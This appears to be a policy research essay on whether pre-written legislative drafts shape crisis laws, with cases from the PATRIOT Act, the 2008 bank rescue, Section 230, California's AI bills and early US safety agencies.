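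Having so much text ready let Congress vote on the bill before its members could read it, but did not make up for the lack of scrutiny. *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* reports that legal scholars generally say the bill was rushed past the usual procedure, and the New York professor says most House Democrats did not get a copy until shortly before the vote.

### The bank rescue of 2008

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo about what to do if the financial crisis got much worse. Swagel (2009) recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions. Its options were for the government to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. They envisaged a $500 billion fund. In April the two men and the Treasury secretary, Henry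 Paulson, took the memo to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They named it after a fire alarm behind glass because they meant it only for an emergency (Bank Director, *Break the Glass*).

Treasury officials couldn't ask Congress for the money that spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought Congress would agree only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was about to collapse, by which time it might be too late. *Recapitalizing the Banking System* (2018), by Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked for the Treasury, adds that a refusal from Congress might have set off the collapse.

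Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets, which was the option Paulson preferred. The House rejected the resulting bill by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171. Congress had added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and some limits on executives' pay, and released only part of the money at first.

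gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, argues that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine almost everything in a crisis law, and says the Treasury drafted its three pages months before the crisis. Swagel describes only a memo of options from the spring, and places the three-page request in the week after Lehman's collapse. He co-wrote the memo, so his account is the better evidence. It means that the options were old but the text that Congress received was probably new.

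The Treasury then dropped the plan it had asked Congress to fund. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and officials learned that they probably couldn't run even small test auctions before December. Ten days after the law passed, they presented the banks with a programme to buy stakes in them instead, another option from the memo. Jester and colleagues reckoned that a dollar of new capital would support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar spent on bad assets would buy one dollar of them. The Treasury could switch because the law also let it buy any financial instrument if it judged the purchase necessary for stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad powers because they doubted that buying assets would be enough.

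The Treasury also had to improvise. On 19 September it guaranteed money-market funds, from which investors had withdrawn about $200 billion in two weeks. Swagel says the Treasury could hardly have foreseen the failure that started the run. Officials designed the guarantee in days, after quick consultations with the industry, and backed it with an emergency fund the Treasury already controlled. Having the money and legal authority in place made up for the lack of a draft.

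### Chernobyl and the Kigali Amendment

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and give help. The agency's experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the agency published them in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, government experts took only about four weeks to turn these guidelines into draft treaties. The main change was to make them binding, although governments left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

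The agency had also been writing advisory codes on reactor safety since the 1970s, but governments didn't turn those into a treaty in 1986. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came in 1994, and it mostly requires countries to report on their reactors and review one another's reports. Experts had prepared text on both subjects, yet governments took five months to agree on binding rules for reporting accidents and eight years to agree on any for reactor safety. The most likely explanation is that governments minded a duty to report accidents much less than outside rules on how to build and run a power station.

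*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, credits the speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate. Its main example of a treaty text prepared in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. According to the paper, a complete American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed and sped up the agreement.

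The amendment's history provides little evidence about crises, because there wasn't one. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the cuts in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own draft the same year and kept resubmitting it. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on the subject in 2013, and India submitted a proposal in 2015. Governments kept the basic mechanism, a schedule of falling limits, but bargained over the dates. Most developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024, while India and several Gulf states got until 2028. Kigali is a counterexample to Friedman's first claim, that real change needs a crisis, and it shows that a draft can stay useful for seven years. It is unclear whether negotiators would have taken longer without a draft to start from.

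### Plans that nobody used

Historians study these plans because governments used them, or something like them, and rarely write about plans that were never used. Suppose advocates have written 200 proposals on a subject, and after a crisis the legislature passes four laws, each resembling a different one of the 200. A historian who starts from the laws finds a prepared proposal behind every one, even though only 2% of the proposals became law. A donor deciding whether to pay for a draft needs to know what share of proposals become law, but almost nobody collects that figure.

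Even the second figure would overstate the influence of earlier proposals. With 200 proposals in circulation, almost any law will resemble one of them, even if the law's drafters never read that proposal. To show that a proposal made a difference, a historian would have to show that without it, legislators would have passed a different law or passed the same one later.

Treasury officials describe a few of the failed proposals in their memoirs. In the autumn of 2007 the department urged large banks to pool more than $75 billion to buy assets from troubled investment vehicles, but the banks couldn't agree on prices. In March 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the government lend all homeowners money to pay down their mortgages. Treasury staff studied the idea and found almost no political support for it. Six months later the government faced a crisis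 over mortgage debt and had $700 billion to spend, but it still didn't adopt Feldstein's proposal.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, had a far better success rate. In March 2020 it published more than 80 recommendations. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into government networks through a software update. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks that drew heavily on the commission's work. According to gabsherm, roughly 80% of the recommendations were implemented within five years. But Congress had already passed about 25 of them in its annual defence bill, days before the hack became public. The commission's members included four sitting legislators, who could add its proposals to a bill that was going to pass anyway.

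gabsherm points out that the texts behind the PATRIOT Act, the bank rescue and the SolarWinds law all came out of relationships within government. An outside group with an equally good draft would presumably do worse, unless it had spent years getting to know the staff who write bills.

The four cases therefore support the weak form of Friedman's claim well and the strong form much less. They also suggest that drafting takes little time and few people. Two officials wrote the Treasury's memo over about two months. An organisation could prepare several such plans a year without taking many people away from alignment research, so the value of a ready draft doesn't by itself show that governance should come first. Gaining legislators' trust takes more time and effort, and a late start would do the most harm there.

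### Hasty laws and organised opposition

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, agrees with Friedman that legislators in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are already available, but she sees this as the problem. In a 2005 article she examined the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its main rules on corporate governance were proposals that reformers had promoted for years. One barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited, although most studies available in 2002 had found no sign that such work made audits worse.

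Romano later generalised this into what she calls the iron law of financial regulation. She argues that legislators act after a crash, when they know least about its causes. They adopt ready-made solutions that fit badly and then find them very hard to revise. She proposes a sunset clause in every financial law passed in response to a crisis, because legislators who vote again after a few years will be better informed.

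John Coffee of Columbia University replied in 2012 that she had overlooked why such laws need a crisis. In normal times banks have money, lobbyists and a strong common interest, while investors and taxpayers are scattered and have other things to think about. Only a crash makes the public angry enough for politicians to defeat the banks. As the anger fades, the industry recovers its influence and regulators become more lenient. A sunset clause would therefore schedule the second vote for a time when the industry is strong and the public has stopped paying attention. Coffee would rather have an imperfect law than wait for a better one that never passes.

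The later history of Congress's crisis laws suggests that each is partly right. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* explains that Congress postponed the expiry of the surveillance powers from December 2005 to March 2006, then made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. The Justice Department and the FBI, the best-organised supporters of those powers, wanted them renewed. After the financial crisis, the best-organised group wanted the new rules loosened. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, even though no sunset clause required it to revisit the rule. Crisis laws are evidently easier to revise than Romano thought, but revisions tend to favour the organised side.

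Renewing an AI safety law would probably be more like renewing financial regulation than renewing surveillance powers, because the developers it restricts are better organised than the people it protects. A sunset clause would therefore be riskier than the PATRIOT Act's history suggests, unless the law had created an agency or an auditing profession with its own reasons to defend it before it expired.

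Romano's criticism of the quality of prepared proposals is harder to answer. The reformers behind Sarbanes-Oxley had waited years for an opening, and the research on their ideas was already available. People drafting AI laws now could use some of the wait to find out whether their proposals would work, which would take some technical research. They could, for example, run the audits they want to make compulsory.

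### Draft treaties and checklists for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues consider a binding international agreement on AI nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China each put national advantage first and international bodies lack enforcement powers and technical staff. They expect a serious crisis to create a narrow opening for agreement, and want governments to prepare for it.

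The first proposal is to write treaties in advance, with a fixed core and interchangeable parts to suit different kinds of crisis. Governments would agree on the wording now and leave enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty for later. A draft that leaves out the hardest questions will save less time than its length suggests. The Kigali negotiators already had a working treaty to amend, and they still spent much of their time on who had to cut how much by when.

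Governments would also agree on triggers. These could be "red lines", such as AI-enabled design of biological weapons, that activate reporting duties when crossed. Domestically, specified conditions would give officials emergency powers to demand data or restrict a system, subject to judicial limits. A trigger has an advantage over a draft because it needs no vote during the emergency. But a legislature has to pass it beforehand, without the pressure of an emergency to build support.

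The last proposal is to give technical experts standing authority. Wilkinson and colleagues want the national AI safety and security institutes, which mostly test models and advise, to have formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. They draw partly on the response to WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was less than a year old, but others accepted its lead because it had the expertise. Even so, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough.

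COVID-19 is their example of failure. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a response plan but no enforcement power, and governments responded separately. National preparations didn't guarantee a good outcome either. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain first and second for readiness, and both then had high death rates. Britain's official inquiry later found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

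Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting international rules if its cause is clear, it harms the major powers equally, and trusted experts and institutions already exist in the field. A cyberattack by AI agents of disputed origin would not meet the first two conditions, however good the draft treaty was. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of these conditions.

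Some people in AI policy have prepared on a smaller scale. A memo written for an event in early 2026 asked every AI organisation to plan for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue, as COVID-19 did a few weeks after that month. Under its plan, each organisation would choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, list the tasks it would carry out in each, and revise the list twice a year. It would then identify what it would wish it had already done, such as getting to know the staff of the relevant congressional committees. The memo acknowledges that most organisations will guess the crisis wrong, and warns that declaring an emergency too soon could discredit everyone else.

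According to the memo, some people found this kind of planning very helpful when they responded to the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but it is the memo author's own report, and being well organised for a crisis is different from changing what a government does about it. The FRONTIER Act is better evidence for Friedman's claim because a draft existed before the attack, though it is still only a bill.

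### What survived from California's vetoed bill

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows how a draft can shape legislation without a disaster. After Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their work and parts of his old bill to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

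| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it (larger developers) |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
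| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | None |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |

The provisions that would have restricted what companies could do disappeared, but most of the disclosure requirements survived. Wiener seems to have learned from the first draft which provisions would meet opposition.

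New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as in SB 1047. Illinois followed in 2026 with its own transparency law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act brought back independent audits, which California had dropped.

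The computing threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order has outlasted the order itself. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a stopgap figure to be used until the Commerce Department chose a better definition. SB 1047 adopted the same figure before Trump revoked the order, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act adopted it afterwards. The lowest estimate that Barnett cites is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 needs about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, so a developer could now build the kind of model that the order was meant to catch while staying far below the threshold.

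## Section 230 and how early internet rules became hard to change

Section 230 of the Communications Act has lasted far longer than the computing threshold in Biden's order. Since 1996 it has protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript* that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, has argued that the law let technology companies escape accountability and has warned Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI. If he is right, Section 230 supports both the premise that early rules last and the fear that mistakes in them last too.

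### Two lawsuits in New York

In the early 1990s, the online service CompuServe hosted about 150 forums. A columnist on one of them posted defamatory comments about a competitor, which sued CompuServe. The digital-rights group EFF explains that CompuServe won because it didn't review what people posted. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court compared the company to a newsstand, which is liable for a libel only if it knows or should know about it.

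Prodigy, a rival service, tried to keep its message boards decent by using screening software and having "Board Leaders" remove posts that broke its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and so responsible for libels its users wrote. After the ruling, a company that tried to remove the worst material faced more legal risk than one that read nothing.

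Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to overturn the Prodigy ruling. The House adopted it 420 to 4, ten weeks after the ruling. The Senate had preferred to punish people who sent indecent material online. Cox writes in *Section 230* that lawmakers put both measures into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 for political reasons.

### What the two main provisions do

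Under the first provision, nobody who provides or uses an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. Under the second, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned him. The restaurant can sue the diner, but the first provision stops it from suing the site. If the site deletes the review, the second provision stops the diner from suing over the deletion. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes that courts have also applied the first provision to deletions, which helps companies because that provision does not require them to act in good faith.

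A site is still liable for material it creates or helps to create, and Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. In 1998, Congress chose a stricter rule for copyright, under which a site that receives a complaint about copied material keeps its protection only if it takes the material down. American companies have worked under this rule for almost as long as they have had Section 230. However, a site may delete lawful material to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

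### How one ruling became settled law

The first federal appeals court to interpret Section 230 read it much more broadly than Congress needed to overturn the Prodigy decision. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one took its place. He argued that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was still a distributor, like a newsstand, and was liable once it knew about the advertisements.

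In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after it received a complaint. The judges feared that liability based on notice would push services to restrict speech and discourage them from policing their own sites. Courts elsewhere were free to disagree, but a commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service says every federal appeals court that considered the question adopted the rule. California's Supreme Court followed in 2006, admitting that the result was troubling but treating the law as settled and leaving any change to Congress. This looks like a process with increasing returns, since each ruling made the next court more likely to agree.

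Five months before the Zeran decision, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Reno v. ACLU* struck down the main indecency provisions that Congress had passed alongside Section 230. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so it survived. Internet companies kept the protection they had gained through a political compromise and escaped most of the restrictions.

Companies then built businesses that depended on Section 230. Without the law, Cox writes, Yelp could be sued over its users' negative comments about restaurants, and TripAdvisor over a disparaging hotel review. Each company that succeeded became another well-funded defender of the law.

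The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, contains a protection similar to Section 230. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had tried to have that protection removed. The agreement doesn't prevent Congress from amending Section 230, because a federal statute prevails over it in American courts. Canada or Mexico could object that the United States had violated the agreement, but that is a much smaller obstacle than finding a majority in Congress.

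### A three-year pause on internet taxes

In 2023 Senator Dick Durbin told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Congress had used Section 230 to free the industry from liability "for a period of time as it came into being". Marcus reprints the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. However, Section 230 has never had an end date.

Cox and Wyden's other early internet law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, had an expiry date, unlike Section 230. For three years, it stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. Congress also set up a commission to recommend a lasting policy. The commission reported in 2000 but couldn't reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations, and Congress extended the pause anyway.

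Congress renewed the ban on taxing internet access again in 2004 and 2007, then several times for short periods in 2014 and 2015. The ban had lapsed for thirteen months before the 2004 renewal, and Congress backdated the new law to cover the gap. In 2016 it made the ban permanent in a customs bill that the Senate passed by 75 votes to 20. The last few states that still taxed internet access had until mid-2020 to stop.

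Until 2016 the ban would have expired if Congress had done nothing, so inertia does not explain its survival. Legislators repeatedly chose to keep it. Their votes are weaker evidence that it was good policy, because members of Congress could take credit for preventing a tax while the states lost the revenue. The history is also a warning about pausing state action to allow time for study, because in this case the study produced no agreement and the pause became permanent. Some people have proposed a similar pause for state AI laws.

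### What Congress has changed

Congress has made one substantial exception to Section 230. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed claims by victims of sex trafficking against Backpage, a classified advertising site. Two years later Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the protection for certain sex-trafficking claims. The votes were 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. Craigslist closed its personal ads in response. Some courts have read the exception fairly narrowly. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a case against Reddit because the victims had alleged only that the site ignored illegal posts, not that it took part in trafficking.

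FOSTA shows that Congress could change the law when members agreed on what to change, but they have seldom agreed since. Members introduced more than 25 bills to amend Section 230 in each of the next two full Congresses, from 2019 to 2022, and none became law. Many of the bills had opposite aims. Some would have encouraged sites to remove more harmful material, and others to leave more lawful material up.

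Presidents of both parties have wanted much larger changes. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and both chambers overrode him. President Biden also called for ending the immunity. In December 2025 Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that, according to Talking Points Memo's *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online*, would repeal the law on 1 January 2027 unless Congress enacted a replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) reports that the bill had ten co-sponsors on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Marcus, who supports the bill, wrote in June 2026 that as far as he knew it had never received a vote.

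Congress has found it easier to add a separate rule than to amend Section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. The House and Senate still have not agreed on wider rules to protect children. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to whether platforms should owe young users a "duty of care". According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee approved its own bills in August 2026, after several senators had called the package passed by the House "toothless".

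### What the courts have changed

The Supreme Court could have narrowed Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube was liable for recommending the group's videos. The justices decided that the family's claims would probably fail under anti-terrorism law anyway, so they didn't rule on Section 230.

Lower courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* contrasts two appeals courts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one held that an algorithm's recommendations can be the platform's own conduct, which Section 230 does not protect. The other dismissed a claim that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. It considered itself bound by its own precedents and called any change "a question for Congress, not for judges".

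Lawyers have also avoided Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product. In 2008 an appeals court rejected this approach in a case against MySpace. A girl had sued the company for lacking safety features that might have kept her from meeting the man who assaulted her, but the judges thought her complaint was really about messages between users. In 2021 a different court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that they said encouraged reckless driving by displaying a user's speed. The company could have removed the filter without changing anything its users wrote.

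The same reasoning now supports thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the verdict the first jury finding that social media apps should be treated as defective products. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback. In August Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers use its apps, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials over claims social media is hurting*.

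Also in August, a federal appeals court let some 2,400 of these suits continue. It ruled that the companies had appealed too early and, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about design. The decision still weakens the law in practice, because a company can no longer immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case and may have to pay for a trial first. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will bear this cost as well as large ones. Early dismissal has been a large part of the law's value. Until 2009, almost all the federal decisions involving Section 230 that survived appeal came before trial.

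Judges have therefore done more than legislators to reduce the protection. Because their decisions leave the statute's text unchanged, the reduction is less secure than an amendment would be. Meta and Google have appealed the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

### Text that an AI writes

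Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's material, so it may not cover what a chatbot writes. Two March 2026 rulings about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook show how courts may apply this distinction. In one, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 because Meta had created that language itself. In the other, investors complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 protected the company. Goldman (2026) notes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the investors in the first case later lost anyway, because federal securities law displaced their claims.

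How legislators approach generative AI shows what they think of Section 230 when they don't have to disturb existing businesses. Durbin and Carson treat the law as an error to avoid, not a model for protecting AI developers. In December 2023 Senator Josh Hawley tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent that would have denied Section 230 protection to generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the attempt by objecting, but one objection is little evidence of how a normal vote would have gone. Some companies would like new protection from liability. Marcus writes that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect AI developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people.

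### The European Union kept its rule and added to it

The EU adopted its own protection for websites in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. A site that hosts users' material is not liable if it doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. This is roughly the newsstand rule that Zeran wanted. The directive also bars governments from requiring sites to monitor everything their users post.

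The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept these rules almost unchanged and added duties. Sites must explain why they remove a post and let users challenge the decision. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million.

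| Early rule | If legislators did nothing | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | It stayed | Made one substantial exception, in 2018 |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | It expired | Renewed it repeatedly, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| EU hosting rules (2000) | They stayed | Kept them in 2022 and added duties |

European legislators were writing a new law anyway, so they could easily have replaced the old liability rule. They kept it, which suggests they approved of it, although European companies had also had two decades to adapt to it. But the European rule gives narrower protection than the American one, so the decision to keep it doesn't show that courts were right in Zeran's case. The new law shows that an early immunity need not prevent later regulation. American legislators who want similar duties face a different obstacle in the First Amendment, which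 limits government interference with speech and would still protect many websites if Congress repealed Section 230.

### Blocked or judged good

A law can last because a few people block a change that most legislators want, or because most legislators prefer the law to the alternatives. The EARN IT Act, which would have removed Section 230's protection for certain claims about child sexual abuse material, provides some evidence of blocking. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it without opposition in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but neither chamber held a floor vote. Critics feared the bill would discourage companies from encrypting private messages, so Senate leaders may have been avoiding a hard argument as well as protecting the industry.

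There is also evidence of support for Section 230. At the Senate hearing in March 2026, members of both parties largely rejected full repeal. Cruz, who had once called for it, now feared that platforms would censor more to avoid lawsuits. Daphne Keller of Stanford, a former Google lawyer, told the senators that the law was "not sacrosanct" but that she hadn't yet seen a better option.

Disagreement among the critics probably explains more than either. Suppose 35 senators want sites to remove more material, 35 want them to remove less, and 30 like the law as it is. Seventy senators are dissatisfied, yet each reform loses by 65 votes to 35 without anyone having to block it. Section 230 would then stay in place, but so would a law passed last year if its critics were just as divided. Being early helped Section 230 mainly by making it the existing law, which critics can replace only if they agree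 on an alternative.

A confidential survey in which legislators ranked the present law against specific replacements would help separate these explanations. If a majority preferred one replacement and it still never passed, somebody would be blocking it. If most ranked the present law first, it would have lasted because legislators preferred it. If most disliked it but no replacement could beat it, the cause would be disagreement over what should replace it. Adding an expiry date, as Durbin and Graham propose, would be a poorer test, because legislators might vote to renew a law they disliked if the only alternative were no law.

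Section 230 and the internet tax ban also relieved companies of a burden, so companies had good reason to defend them. Early internet laws that restricted what people could publish were much less durable. The indecency provisions lasted sixteen months, and courts blocked the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 before it took effect. AI safety rules would mostly impose burdens on companies, so Section 230's thirty years are a poor guide to how long such rules would last.

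A closer precedent is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, also from 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It has been in force since 2000 despite the cost to companies. Congress left the detailed rules to the Federal Trade Commission, which revised them in 2013 and 2025 without a new statute.

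## Regulatory agencies founded after disasters and how long their powers last

The Federal Trade Commission could update the rules on children's privacy because Congress had already put it in charge of them. People who want an AI regulator, such as Amodei, whose plan is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, hope for a similar arrangement. Several American safety agencies got their main powers after a disaster. Their histories help show how much the disaster mattered compared with earlier preparation, and how much of the power Congress granted them is still in force.

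### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers died in the House. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60, and an inspection bill failed two years later. But the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, as *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen.

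Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and five other states followed within about a decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws achieved almost nothing because they covered only travel within each state.

Early in 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat inspection bill at President Van Buren's urging. The House acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing 151 people. The resulting law was the first federal safety regulation, and it was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the law didn't say what they should look for, and looking at a boiler revealed little about its strength. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, his only income from the job. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

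Congress replaced this system fourteen years later. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. The law created the Steamboat Inspection Service and had the government pay its inspectors. They had to test every boiler each year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order repairs at any time and decide who was fit to work as an engineer or pilot. Owners on the western rivers supported much of the law because the government would now pay for inspections.

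Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the 1838 law made boilers safer. After the 1852 law, explosions per million person-miles averaged about 63% below the earlier trend. That trend was already falling steeply, by roughly three-quarters between 1835 and 1851. Better pumps and gauges also spread just before 1852, so the law may not account for the whole difference. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal regulation, which would weaken the case for putting governance before technical work. But the research took a long time to help. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its findings, and few people on the rivers knew about them until the Patent Office published long extracts in 1849.

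The Steamboat Inspection Service's powers have outlasted the agency itself. It merged with another bureau in 1932, and the Coast Guard, which took over the work during the Second World War, still inspects passenger vessels. The power to inspect did not guarantee good inspections. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about a thousand people, a few weeks after an inspector had approved its rotten life preservers.

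### New drugs in 1938 and 1962

Under a 1906 law, the American government could act against impure or mislabelled medicines once they were on sale, but companies didn't have to test medicines before selling them. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a much stricter bill, drafted mostly by officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It spent five years in Congress. Drug companies wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize the same product in many places at once, and apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the agency's limits on pesticide residues. The Federal Trade Commission successfully lobbied to keep control of advertising.

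In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Its staff had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The drug killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA tracked down most of the remaining stock, but could legally seize it only because it was sold as an "elixir" and contained no alcohol.

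In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the 1933 bill, writes that there was seldom any reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the fight was over how strong it would be. His account differs from the usual story, told by Ballentine (1981) in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, that these deaths rescued a stalled bill. Cavers also thinks the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions of the bill, because none of them required proof of safety before sale. The drafters had not proposed a licensing system, which Cavers considered politically impossible.

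After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill requiring drug makers to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and Congress put a similar provision into the larger Act the next month. This power, the FDA's most important, had not been in the text that reformers had spent five years defending. Their preparation still helped, because they could add the new clause to a bill that was already close to passage.

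Carpenter and Sin (2007) examine the same law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. In what they call the tragedy narrative, a dramatic event exposes the failings of an unregulated market, and public outcry drives politicians to act. The competing capture theory holds that industries obtain the regulation they want. Cavers's account fits the tragedy narrative only in part. The deaths produced the safety clause, but he recalls that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. The poisonings got far more coverage than the bill, so legislators may have acted because they expected an outcry.

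Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object within a set time, normally sixty days. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Few of those children were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

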